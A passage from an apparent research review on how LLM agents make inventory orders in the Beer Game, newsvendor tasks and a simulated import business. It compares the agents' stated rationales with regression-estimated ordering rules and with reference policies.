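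Expanding the rule gives stock a weight of −α and the supply line a weight of −αβ, so β is the supply line's weight divided by the stock's weight. *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (Paine, 2021) uses θ = 0.36, α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and T = 17 as typical values for Sterman's players. A player with those values who expects orders of 8 cases a week, owes customers 10 cases and has 30 cases on order would order 8 + 0.26 × (17 + 10 − 0.34 × 30), or about 12 cases.

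The effect of β is easiest to see after a sudden shortage. Suppose a shop sells 10 cases a week, receives each order three weeks later and wants 40 cases in stock. In week 1, a flood ruins all 40. Two managers each try to close the whole gap at once (α = 1), but one counts the supply line in full and the other ignores it. The table shows the stock just before each order, after the week's delivery and sales.

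| Week | Stock (β = 1) | Order (β = 1) | Stock (β = 0) | Order (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 10 | 120 | 0 |
| 7 | 40 | 10 | 120 | 0 |

The second manager replaced the missing 40 cases three times and will not order again until week 15. With a β of 0.34, the stock would peak at about 84.

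Sterman estimated the four parameters separately for 44 players, using the 11 of 48 games with accurate enough records. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The average β was 0.34, and only five players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. The teams' costs were about ten times the costs under the same rule with the best parameter values, which include α = 1 and β = 1.

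The factory player on the Grizzly team had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases a week to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. The factory player on the Suds team faced a larger surge, to 50 cases a week, but had a β of about 1 and began cutting orders before the backlog peaked.

These estimates have limits that apply to LLM agents too. For two-thirds of the players, Sterman could not distinguish θ from zero, apparently because the orders they received varied too little to show how strongly they responded. A low β is also not always a mistake for a single firm. Paine simulated a chain of typical players and searched for the parameters that would minimize the whole chain's cost if only one player changed. The best β was 0.98 for the retailer but 0.05 for the factory.

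### How people explain their own orders

Customer demand in the game rose from 4 cases a week to 8 and stayed there. When Sterman asked the players afterward to sketch it, most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases a week to a peak of between 12 and 40 and then collapsed. Most players blamed their results on the customers, and few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings.

Sterman collected these explanations at the end, not with each order, so they cannot be matched with particular quantities. They are also partly right. Orders reaching the Grizzly factory rose fivefold, so "the distributor is ordering more" would have been a true reason for going from 4 cases to 20, but it would not have been enough to explain 50. Explaining 50 also requires the β of 0, and players rarely mentioned anything like it.

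Gavirneni and Isen (2010), in *Anatomy of a Newsvendor Decision*, recorded 21 business students as they thought aloud about a single newsvendor order. Six students correctly worked out the cost of a leftover unit and the cost of a missed sale, and knew the demand distribution, but could not turn these into the right quantity. Another correctly calculated that an order of 10,000 would break even at 3,333 sales, but did not know what to do with that figure and ordered 9,000 "to be conservative".

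The sequence in which students mentioned the two risks may also have mattered. Those who mentioned leftovers before missed sales ordered 13,700 units on average, compared with 11,173 for those who mentioned missed sales first. Gavirneni and Isen call their findings exploratory, and the difference could easily be chance, since the groups had 10 and 11 students and individual orders ranged from 0 to 20,000. If the difference is real, counting the factors each student mentioned would not reveal it, because both groups mentioned both risks.

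In *Unpacking the cognitive processes of the boundedly rational newsvendor*, Niranjan, Ghosalya and colleagues (2023) combined interviews with eye tracking in five experiments. As in the wodget game, past demand was irrelevant. In some interviews, people said they intended not to rely on it, but their gaze indicated that it still affected their orders to varying degrees. Training people, and even showing them the optimal solution, reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

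People can sincerely plan to ignore a number and still be influenced by it, so a stated intention that doesn't match later orders need not be a lie. An LLM agent's statement that "past demand is irrelevant here" also needs to be checked against its later orders. Those orders are the main evidence, because eye tracking has no direct equivalent for an LLM agent and looking at a number is not the same as using it.

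### Estimated rules for LLM agents

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran regressions on Beer Game agents built on DeepSeek and GPT models. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases a week. Some teams consisted of ordinary models (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1), some of reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5), and some had one reasoning model among three ordinary ones. Each line-up played 32 games of 20 weeks in which agents saw only their own firm's records, and another 32 in which they also saw the other firms' stock and backlogs. The regression was:

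order = a₀ + a_I × stock + a_R × incoming orders + a_S × shipments received + a_N × supply line + a_t × week + error

An agent normally orders less when it has more stock on the shelf or on order, so the weights on those two quantities, a_I and a_N, should both be negative. Jiang and colleagues do not say so, but their test makes sense only if both are. If the agent treats a case on order like a case on the shelf, the two weights are equal. If it underweights the supply line, a_N is closer to zero and therefore greater than a_I. In Sterman's notation, a_I is −α and a_N is −αβ, so an a_I of −0.4 and an a_N of −0.1 would mean a β of 0.25.

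They found a_N greater than a_I in every line-up, for both model families, with and without shared information. Each sign test, on 128 cases (presumably four agents in each of 32 games), gave a p-value below 0.001.

This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because the paper reports p-values and no coefficients. A sign test only counts how many cases go each way, and about 83 out of 128 would be enough for that p-value. The agents may therefore have ignored the supply line or discounted it only slightly, and up to a third may not have underweighted it at all. The all-reasoning teams also passed the threshold, although without shared information their costs were 35% lower than the ordinary teams' for DeepSeek and 12% lower for GPT. They may have had a higher β, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

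Jiang and colleagues applied the same test to some systems that do not use language. A fixed formula that subtracts incoming shipments showed no underweighting (p = 0.99), which suggests that the test works. Agents trained by trial and error, which write no reasons, did underweight the supply line, so imitation of human writing is a less obvious explanation here than for the newsvendor errors. The prompt may also contribute. In the version without shared information, it tells agents to rely on demand, inventory, backlog and arriving deliveries, but a supply line also includes cases the supplier has not yet shipped.

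For the newsvendor problem, Zhao and colleagues estimated two simpler rules. One is anchoring, where an agent starts from average demand and moves only part of the way to the best order. The anchoring factor k is 1 minus the adjustment score used for GPT-4 and the students, so an agent that orders the best quantity has a k of 0. For a high-margin product, GPT-4o had factors of 1 and 0.925, depending on whether the prompt described the task in terms of profits or losses. GPT-4.1 had 0.405, DeepSeek-V3 had 1.375, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring. Zhao and colleagues count GPT-4.1 among the models that overcame the bias, but for the 3-franc wodget, its factor would still mean ordering about 195 instead of 225. A prompt that encouraged more reflective thinking cut the factor for Qwen-2.5 from 0.7 to about 0.25.

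DeepSeek-V3's factor does not fit anchoring and insufficient adjustment, because the model moved away from the best order, to about 122 wodgets in the same example. The factor, k, is the average order expressed in different units, so it cannot distinguish an agent that calculates 225 and trims it for safety from one that starts at 150 and edges upward if their average orders are the same, though their rationales might.

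The other rule is demand chasing, which Zhao and colleagues measure as the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand, ρ(q_t, d_{t−1}). A positive correlation indicates chasing. They found much less chasing in LLMs than in people. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4 tended to move its order toward the latest demand figure. The two studies tested different models, but they also used different measures, which can give different results for the same agent. For example, an agent that closes 5% of the distance to the latest demand in every round always moves toward it, but the long-run correlation is only about 0.3, and 20 rounds are too few to distinguish that reliably from zero.

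Neither study compared its estimates with the agents' written reasons. Jiang and colleagues could make this comparison, because their agents wrote out their reasoning before each of about 61,000 orders. They use a pair of examples to show that an agent considers shared information when it has it.

### When rationales cite a factor that seems to have no weight

Suppose that someone did make the comparison, for an invented agent that manages a shop for 40 weeks. Its rationales mention the supply line in 34 of those weeks, in sentences such as "With 12 in stock and 31 on the way, I will order 18." The regression gives:

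order = 14 + 0.6 × last week's sales − 0.5 × stock − 0.02 × supply line

The margin of error on the last weight is ±0.08. If sales and stock are the same in two weeks but the agent has 20 units on order in one and 60 in the other, its estimated orders differ by less than one unit. Even at the edge of the margin of error, it would order only 4 fewer units in the second week. An agent that counted units on order like units on the shelf would order 20 fewer.

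A near-zero weight on the supply line may mean that the agent ignores the supply line when ordering, despite writing about it, but the weight can also have other causes.

One difficulty is that the inputs move together. Suppose a different agent does follow a base-stock rule with a target of 90, so its stock and supply line add up to 90 after each order. If customers then buy 17 units, the total falls to 73 and the agent orders 17. As long as it can meet all demand, it always orders what it sold the week before. "Order up to 90" and "reorder last week's sales" then produce the same numbers, and no regression on that record can tell them apart. If the analyst includes last week's sales and leaves out stock or the supply line because it adds nothing, the regression fits perfectly and gives the supply line no weight, although the agent counts it in every order.

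The two rules produce different orders when something unusual happens. If a storm destroys a shipment of 20, the base-stock agent orders 20 extra, but the agent that copies last week's sales does not. Inputs that overlap heavily but not perfectly usually produce a very wide margin of error. The shop agent's margin is narrow, so such overlap is an unlikely explanation in its case.

The regression may also have the wrong form. For example, the agent might order 0.4 units less for each unit on order in ordinary weeks, but 0.4 units more when ships are late, because it takes a long list of undelivered orders as a sign of trouble. If the two kinds of week are equally common and otherwise similar, the effects cancel and the average weight is about zero, even though the rationales could be accurate in every week. Separate regressions for weeks with and without late ships would show the pattern.

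The mention may also carry no information, because the agent's weekly report lists the supply line, and a model that summarizes its inputs before ordering will repeat the figure whether or not it uses it. An agent that writes "With 12 in stock and 31 on the way, I will order 18" has not claimed that the 31 units reduced the order. A fairer test would use only rationales that state an effect, such as "31 are on the way, so I can order less". The analyst could then check whether orders in those weeks were lower than sales and stock alone would predict. If they were not, the orders would not support the agent's claim.

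### Asking a model for its weights

An experimenter can avoid having to interpret mentions by asking for numbers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) compared models' self-reported weights with weights estimated from their decisions, using consumer choices instead of orders. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each character's five weights at random between −100 and 100 and left them out of the training text.

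They then had the models make new choices for each character and used logistic regression, the standard regression for either-or decisions, to estimate the weights the models used. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the extra training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo does not explain the result.

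A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. Training the models on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for choices on which the models had received no extra training, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

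This test is easier than explaining an order because the question supplied the five attributes, while an ordering agent has to decide which factors to mention. The models also had to describe only their general preferences, not explain a particular choice they had just made.

It is also unclear how the models arrived at their answers. Plunkett and colleagues raise the possibility, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) stresses, that the training stored a fact about the preferences and the model later retrieves it without monitoring its decision process. A correct report may be just as useful for forecasting an agent's orders either way. The difference would matter if further training changed the agent's policy but not the stored description.

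Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn to choose well long before it can describe its choices. They trained open-weight Qwen3 models of several sizes on the same kind of task. Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become as accurate. In the 4-billion and 8-billion models, the reported weights ended up negatively correlated with the weights in use.

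How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where in the network training stores them. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough.

None of these experiments involved ordering, but they suggest that a firm that fine-tuned a model on its own purchasing records could end up with an agent that orders well but misdescribes how it chooses quantities. The firm would have to test the agent's stated reasons separately, because good orders would not be evidence that those reasons were accurate.

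### Different orders from the same situation

An estimated rule predicts one order for each situation, and any departure from that prediction counts as error. With an LLM agent, some of that error is randomness in the agent itself. Long and colleagues ran 30 Beer Games with Qwen-3 4B in all four positions, with the same prompts and customer demand each time. The retailer's orders varied a little from game to game, and the orders of the firms further up the chain varied much more. The variation also grew over the weeks. When the researchers held demand at four cases every week, the orders still differed between games.

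Two games that start in the same position and face the same demand can diverge only if an agent orders different amounts when given the same information. Later differences are harder to interpret. By week 15, the distributor may have a backlog in one game and a full warehouse in the other, so its orders should differ even if it follows exactly the same rule in both.

Long and colleagues tried to remove the randomness by giving the agent the same prompt 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer as the order. The orders still varied substantially, and using the median gave similar results. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and that noisy sampling is not the main problem. But a median of 100 answers should vary much less than a single answer, so a good part of the remaining spread probably comes from the chain magnifying small differences.

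Reinforcement learning on simulated games helped more. It cut the standard deviation of Qwen-3 4B's total costs across runs from 26% of the average to 13% and made its orders much more consistent. If the training leaves the model's reasons as accurate as before, a single rationale might then be more representative of the policy. This is worth checking, because Atkinson and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got better at choosing while its self-reports got worse, although the task and training method were different.

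Randomness also limits what a true rationale shows about an agent's usual orders. An agent might receive the same weekly report three times and order 20 units citing steady demand, 24 citing a small safety margin, and 40 citing the danger of a shortage. Each reason could be true of its order, but a manager who read only the third would overestimate what the agent usually buys in that situation.

People are also inconsistent from week to week. When Sterman replaced each Beer Game player with a rule estimated from that player's orders, costs fell by about 5%, because the rules left out the players' erratic changes. However, an experimenter cannot have a person replay week 12 from the same starting point with no memory of the first attempt.

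A researcher could easily do this with an LLM agent by presenting one report a hundred times and checking whether the reasons vary with the orders. If the agent cites the danger of a shortage mainly when it orders close to 40, the rationale contains information about why it ordered 40 and not 20 on that occasion. The rationale doesn't contain that information if the agent cites the danger just as often when ordering 20.

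## Correct diagnoses and costly orders in a simulated import business

A regression can show which inputs affected an agent's orders, but not whether the agent understood its situation. An agent that writes "the port is congested, so I am ordering extra" may be right about the congestion and still respond with a poor order. Researchers call it a knowing-doing gap when an agent states a correct belief, or computes the right answer, and still acts badly. Most of the evidence for this gap comes from games and bandit tasks (repeated bets on options with unknown payoffs), where researchers can compute the right choice.

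Deb and Krishnan looked for a gap between agents' stated reasons and their orders, using their simulated electronics importer. In runs completed in July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each completed 50 versions of the 26-week ordering task once. The prompt explained the rules and costs but gave no advice on strategy. The 200 runs produced 5,200 weekly rationales to compare with the true state of the simulated world. Other business simulations do not grade what agents say they believe. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a vending machine and scores its final net worth. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulated supermarket on measures such as survival, sales and net worth.

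### Six hidden conditions

Six conditions affect the importer's costs, and each moves at random between normal and troubled states. The agent sees only symptoms.

| Hidden condition | Trouble | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 26 or 30 units a week in a temporary rise, 14 in a lasting decline (normally 20) | Noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Cheapest supplier | Ships nothing, or closes for good | A scorecard that rates it one grade too well |
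| Freight rates | About four times normal | A noisy price index |
| Port | Congestion or a customs hold | A noisy waiting time, about 1 day when clear and 16 when congested |
| Product quality | About 6% of units defective | A noisy inspection grade |
| Suez Canal | Closure | Exact ship counts, which look the same in a false alarm and in the first week of a closure |

The agent can pay $30 to learn the true state of the canal and $25 to learn the supplier's. It can also pay for protection. Sea freight takes three weeks and normally costs $4 a unit, before supplier discounts and surcharges. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the next week and is limited to 20 units a week. Since a missed sale costs $20, flying in a unit is worthwhile only if it has at least a 75% chance of preventing one, ignoring any later use of the unit.

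The agent's orders have no effect on the hidden conditions. A random seed fixes every change in those conditions and every noisy reading before the run begins, so all four models faced the same 26 weeks on each seed. Deb and Krishnan chose their 50 seeds from a pool of 200. They discarded seeds on which reading the symptoms made little difference to costs, and deliberately included many with several problems at once. Twelve of the 50 have short, separate disruptions. Fifteen, the persistent group, have a long spell of port congestion that overlaps with a rise in demand. The other 23 have three or more problems at once. At least one condition was in trouble in 677 of the 1,300 weeks, so the results describe a business under heavy strain.

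### What the reference policy may know

An agent that runs up high costs may have misread the symptoms, or it may have read them correctly and ordered badly. To distinguish these cases, Deb and Krishnan compare each run with two other policies on the same seed. The first is the base-stock rule, whose target stays at about 93 units whatever the symptoms. The second is a Bayesian policy that receives the same weekly report as the agent.

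For each hidden condition, the Bayesian policy keeps a probability for every possible state. Each week it computes how likely each state is to follow from the last one, then adjusts those probabilities to fit the new report. When trouble is brewing at the canal, for example, the chance of a closure the next week is 0.50 and the chance of a false alarm is 0.20. Both make the ship counts crash, so after a crash the probability of a real closure is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.20), or about 71%. The next week's counts then show which it was.

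The policy then draws about 200 possible futures from these probabilities, tests a few actions on all of them and chooses the one with the lowest average cost. It can order nothing, four weeks of expected demand or six weeks, and it can choose the route and supplier. When the risk is high enough, the options also include protection such as air freight.

If the comparison policy could instead see the true state of the canal, the comparison would count some reasonable decisions as mistakes. For example, an agent might see the counts crash and send 40 units around the Cape of Good Hope for an extra $2 each. If the canal was actually open, the policy would have used it and paid $80 less, so the comparison would count the $80 as the agent's mistake. But avoiding the canal was reasonable because, given what the agent knew, the canal had a 71% chance of being closed.

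*RetailBench* has a privileged reference policy of this kind, which has direct access to suppliers' quality scores and the effects of news events, while the agents have to infer them from returns, reviews and headlines. The policy finished with a net worth of 131,510, against 24,351 for the best model, GPT-5.5. Some of that difference comes from the agents' missing information and some from their poor decisions, but the totals do not show how much comes from each. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating the policy as a directly comparable baseline.

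Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, express the division as an equation:

regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

Regret is what an agent can expect to lose by not taking the best action in the true state. It has two parts. The belief-action gap is the loss the agent could have avoided by acting well on its own beliefs, and the value of perfect information is what it would gain from learning the true state before acting. Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities for the model gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze, estimating its beliefs from its internal activity. When the model reasoned before moving, its regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The belief-action gap fell twice as much, from 0.467 to 0.268, but half of that reduction was offset by a rise in the value of perfect information from 0.214 to 0.314.

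The Bayesian policy in the import simulation has no access to hidden information, which removes most of this problem. But Deb and Krishnan disclose that it still has one advantage over the agents. The policy is given the simulation's true parameters, such as the 85% chance that port congestion continues for another week, while the agents get only a description in words. An agent that expects congestion to clear in two weeks, when it usually lasts longer, will order badly because of that mistaken belief. Part of its shortfall against the Bayesian policy then comes from not knowing the parameters.

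### Scoring the orders and the beliefs

Deb and Krishnan place each run's total cost on a scale between the two reference policies:

skill = (base-stock cost − agent's cost)/(base-stock cost − Bayesian cost)

The Bayesian policy samples randomly, so its cost is averaged over 20 repetitions. On seed 1, the base-stock rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was (9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932) = 562/2,169, or 0.26, which means it achieved about a quarter of the saving that the Bayesian policy made by using the symptoms.

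An agent scores below zero if its costs are higher than the base-stock rule's. In 33 of 196 scored runs, the agent scored above 1, which can happen because the Bayesian policy is designed to minimize expected cost and may still cost more than the agent in a given run. On one seed, the base-stock rule cost less than the Bayesian policy, which makes the score meaningless, so the averages exclude that seed.

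Two other measures use the rationales. A disruption is an unbroken run of weeks with one condition in trouble, and detection lag is the number of weeks from its start until the agent first names it. A week counts as correctly diagnosed if the agent names at least one condition that is in trouble, and the knowing-doing rate is the share of those weeks in which stock still fell short of demand.

A small model, gpt-5-mini, labels each rationale with the conditions that the agent presents as current problems. It is given only the rationale and the list of six conditions, not which of them are actually present. Blaming late arrivals on port congestion counts as naming congestion. "Freight remains cheap" does not count as naming freight, and a precaution against a problem that has not appeared does not count either.

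To check the grader, Deb and Krishnan read 30 rationales, including 10 that it had marked as correct diagnoses, and agreed with all 10. That is encouraging, but a grader that was right only three times in four would pass this test about once in 18 attempts. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 100 weeks. It listed exactly the same conditions as gpt-5-mini in only 43% of them, but the two agreed in 89% on which real problems the agent had named, and only this affects the scores. Both checks used an early set of runs on 20 seeds. Deb and Krishnan used the same grader for later runs, including those of models added afterward, but did not repeat the checks.

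Results can depend heavily on the choice of grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three automatic graders judge whether models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answers to exam questions. On the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, the graders found rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. One model ranked first under one grader and seventh under another. The graders disagreed most when a model mentioned a hint without clearly treating it as a reason. Deb and Krishnan ask their grader an easier question, whether the text mentions a problem, but small differences between models could still come from the grading.

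### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

The table lists the models by mean skill. The last column covers all three groups of seeds.

| Model | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it beat the base-stock rule | Disruptions named | Correctly diagnosed weeks with a stockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 88% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 88% | 34% |
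| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 87% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 84% | 26% |

All four models named most of the 283 disruptions, usually in the week they began, with average lags between 0.32 and 0.42 weeks. Grok and DeepSeek had the shortest lags, yet on average they spent more than a rule that ignores symptoms. DeepSeek beat the base-stock rule on more than half the seeds but did much worse than it on some of the others. The scoring scale can also magnify losses. Wasting $1,000 lowers the score by 0.46 on seed 1, but by more than 1.4 on the three scored seeds where the reference policies were less than $700 apart.

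In the persistent group, between 34% and 43% of correctly diagnosed weeks ended in a stockout, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 24% for short, separate disruptions. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at choosing actions rather than at working out what is happening.

The results support a weaker version of that conclusion. Naming a condition is only a rough sign of understanding it. "Demand" counts as a correct diagnosis whether the agent thinks demand has risen or fallen, and "port" counts however long the agent expects the congestion to last, although these beliefs should affect the order most. The published measures also ignore false alarms. An agent that complained about all six conditions every week would be scored as detecting every disruption with no lag. If Grok or DeepSeek often paid for protection against problems that did not exist, part of their excess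 cost would come from misreading the symptoms.

A stricter test would compute the best response to the agent's own belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) did this in simple repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The best response to a model's own belief about the opponent earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. In the import business, an agent would have to state probabilities, such as "a 70% chance that the port stays blocked next week", as well as name problems. A planner could then find the order with the lowest expected cost under that belief, and the extra expected cost of the agent's actual order would measure its failure to act on the belief.

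At least one newer model can beat a simple rule. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a network of 20 vending machines to run for 180 days, and compared them with an inventory rule that uses only observable information. Four models finished behind the rule, but GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs, with average net assets of 309,000 yuan against 211,000. The task also includes pricing and product choice, and its scores do not separate good diagnosis from good action.

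### An agent that stops ordering

Claude Sonnet 5's run on seed 1, which had a skill of 0.26, is also Deb and Krishnan's main example of a correct diagnosis followed by a bad response. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose to about 30 units a week from week 20.

Claude noticed the trouble in week 16, when the waiting time reached 10 days. It decided to skip that week's sea order and reassess when conditions had "hopefully" eased. But an order sent in week 16 would not reach the port until week 19, so the current queue mattered only as a clue to how long the queue would be then. Claude's rationale included little about the week 19 queue beyond the hope that conditions would ease.

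By week 22, Claude had been out of stock for two weeks. It noted that it had 104 units in transit, which it described as four to five weeks of cover, and ordered nothing, writing that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". Claude ended four weeks in a row with no stock, and each of those weeks cost it $660 to $823.

Unlike Beer Game players, who tend to forget the goods they have on order, Claude counted every unit. The base-stock rule would also have ordered nothing, since 104 is more than its target of 93. But Claude wrongly treated those units as cover for the current shortage when, by its own diagnosis, the port was holding shipments back. It also overestimated how long they would last. At 30 units a week, 104 units last about three and a half weeks.

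The refusal to order in week 22 probably cost nothing. A new sea order would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, just as the port cleared and the delayed shipments landed together. The simulation then had only two weeks left, with expected demand of about 60 units, and 104 units were already on the way. Air freight could have helped sooner, but 20 units a week, each costing $5 less than a missed sale, would have saved at most $100 a week. Most of the avoidable loss in those weeks must therefore have come from earlier decisions.

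This run also cost less than the base-stock rule, as did all of Claude's runs in the persistent group. On the nine seeds where Claude did worse than the rule, its main problem was instead that it overreacted to real disruptions. On each of those seeds, it spent more on air freight than the total amount by which its costs exceeded the rule's, and about nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption.

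### An agent that buys too much protection

DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted even more on seed 25. The canal closed in week 4 and reopened after week 5. DeepSeek identified the closure at once and wrote in its rationale that the Cape was "the only safe route". Within two weeks it had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flown in extra units and ordered 80 more on top of 117 already in transit. Those 197 units were about ten weeks of normal demand.

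In week 6, DeepSeek correctly wrote that the canal was reopening, but it could not cancel the orders. Stock costs $1 per unit per week even at sea, so 197 units cost nearly $200 a week to hold. Total costs ran between $610 and $814 a week through week 8, and the run finished with a skill of −1.45. Locking in the freight rate contributed little to this result. The lock is free, and DeepSeek took it at 1.02 times the normal rate, so it lost money only if rates fell. The extra stock may have helped somewhat, because a customs hold blocked the port in weeks 6 and 7.

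Deb and Krishnan suggest that overspending explains why Grok and DeepSeek did so badly overall. They base this on reading individual runs and did not break down the two models' costs. They also note that these models had the lowest stockout rates in correctly diagnosed weeks, but this is weak support, because GPT-5.4 had the highest skill and its rate matched DeepSeek's 26% to the nearest percentage point.

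The paper uses GPT-5.4 as its example of an agent that does too little. GPT-5.4 never fixed its freight rate on 87% of the seeds with a spike in freight prices, and never ordered an inspection on 63% of the seeds with defective goods, although its rationales named both problems. Much of this restraint may have been sensible. Fixing the rate during a spike locks in the high price, so the time to do it is before the spike. An inspection costs $40 and catches about 70% of the defects. When 6% of units are defective, a batch of 20 contains 1.2 bad ones on average, which cost $18 in total to rework. Even if each lost unit also caused a $20 missed sale, inspecting the batch would save only about $29, less than the inspection costs, so an agent that notes poor quality may still have a good reason not to inspect.

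### Why diagnosed weeks still end in stockouts

Every model ran out of stock more often in troubled weeks that it diagnosed correctly than in those it missed (34% versus 19% for Claude, and 24% versus 12% for Grok). The diagnoses probably did not cause the difference. Severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts, and a stockout may itself prompt an agent to look for an explanation.

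Delivery times contribute too, since even a perfect response to a new disruption may come too late to help in the first few weeks. The knowing-doing rate still counts those weeks against the agent. It also treats every shortage alike. In the sample report for week 10, the importer served 27 of the 29 units demanded, and that shortfall counts the same as a week with nothing to sell.

Some of these stockouts were therefore unavoidable, but the published figures do not show how many, because Deb and Krishnan do not report the Bayesian policy's stockout rate for the same weeks. Rates of 34% to 43% would look ordinary if that policy ran out in 30% of the troubled weeks in the persistent group, but alarming if it ran out in 5%.

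Each model also played each seed only once. Deb and Krishnan set the temperature to 0, which reduces randomness but does not reliably remove it. In the repeated Beer Games of Long and colleagues, the standard deviation of total costs was 26% of the mean for Qwen-3 4B and as high as 52% for another model. The importer's costs may vary less, because only one agent makes decisions. But even at 26%, the standard deviation for Claude's run on seed 1 would be about $2,200, as large as the difference in cost between the two reference policies, so its score of 0.26 could easily have been negative.

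Averages over 49 seeds are much steadier. If every seed were that noisy, a model's mean skill would have a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.2. The 0.62 gap between Claude and Grok is too large for chance alone to explain, but chance alone could explain the gaps between GPT-5.4 and Claude and between Grok and DeepSeek.

### A bad order with an honest reason

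The knowing-doing rate is different from the share of rationales that do not match the orders. In week 22, Claude wrote that it should not order more and then ordered nothing, so it passes on execution consistency. That decision also follows from its stated reasons, that several weeks of stock were on the way and that more would only add costs. Its belief that plenty of stock was coming may well have been the real reason it ordered nothing. Its mistake was in how it got from the diagnosis to the order, and the rationale includes that faulty step.

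An agent can correctly name the port congestion and still run out of stock for quite different reasons:

- It says that it will order nothing because enough is on the way, and orders nothing.
- It says that it will order 60 units, and does, but they arrive three weeks too late.
- It says that it will order 60 units and submits an order for 20.
- It says that it is ordering 30 units because of the port, but it would have ordered 30 anyway.

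The words and the order disagree only in the last two cases, yet all four raise the knowing-doing rate by the same amount. The rate can also miss mismatches completely. An agent that always kept 300 units on the shelf would almost never run out, even if it invented a new reason for its order each week.

Some rationales include an order quantity. In week 4, for example, DeepSeek wrote that it was "Ordering 40 via Cape/spot". Deb and Krishnan do not report how often such quantities matched the orders the agents submitted.

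## Checking each step from reasoning to action where the right answer can be computed

The knowing-doing rate does not show where an agent went wrong. To find out, a researcher needs the agent to write down each step and a way to compute what that step should have produced. Poker and bandit tasks allow both. Neither involves ordering stock, but the same method can be used for tasks that do.

### Poker with labelled steps

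In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the rest of the table. On each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet), raise the bet, or check, which means passing when there is no bet to match. To decide whether a call is worth its price, a player can compare two numbers. Equity is the chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of the call as a share of the pot after paying it:

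pot odds = call/(pot + call)

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player with an equity of 0.42 wins the 60 chips 42% of the time, so calling returns about 25 chips on average for the 10 put in. Ignoring later bets, calling makes money whenever equity is higher than the pot odds.

In June 2026, Wang filled all four seats at a simulated poker table with copies of one model, each given a different prompt. For every decision, a program estimated the player's equity from 500 random simulations and chose a reference action: fold if equity was below the pot odds, call if the two were within 0.05 of each other, and raise if equity was higher than that. This rule gives a fixed standard for every decision, but an expert would not play this way, since pot odds show whether a call is profitable, not whether a raise is.

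In a further set of games, the prompt also required four labelled lines before each action, for equity, pot odds, the rule and the decision. These lines make it possible to check whether the submitted action matches the decision line (execution consistency) and whether the decision follows from the other three lines (derivation validity).

### How a parser produces false mismatches

One of the prompts asked the model to reason in ordinary prose and then state its decision on a separate line. Wang measured execution consistency on these responses in two ways. The first used a parser that searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call". By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, acted against its own conclusion 26.4% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 22.0% of the time. The second used a program that read the decision line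 instead, and the mismatch rate was between 0.7% and 1.8% for these two models and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

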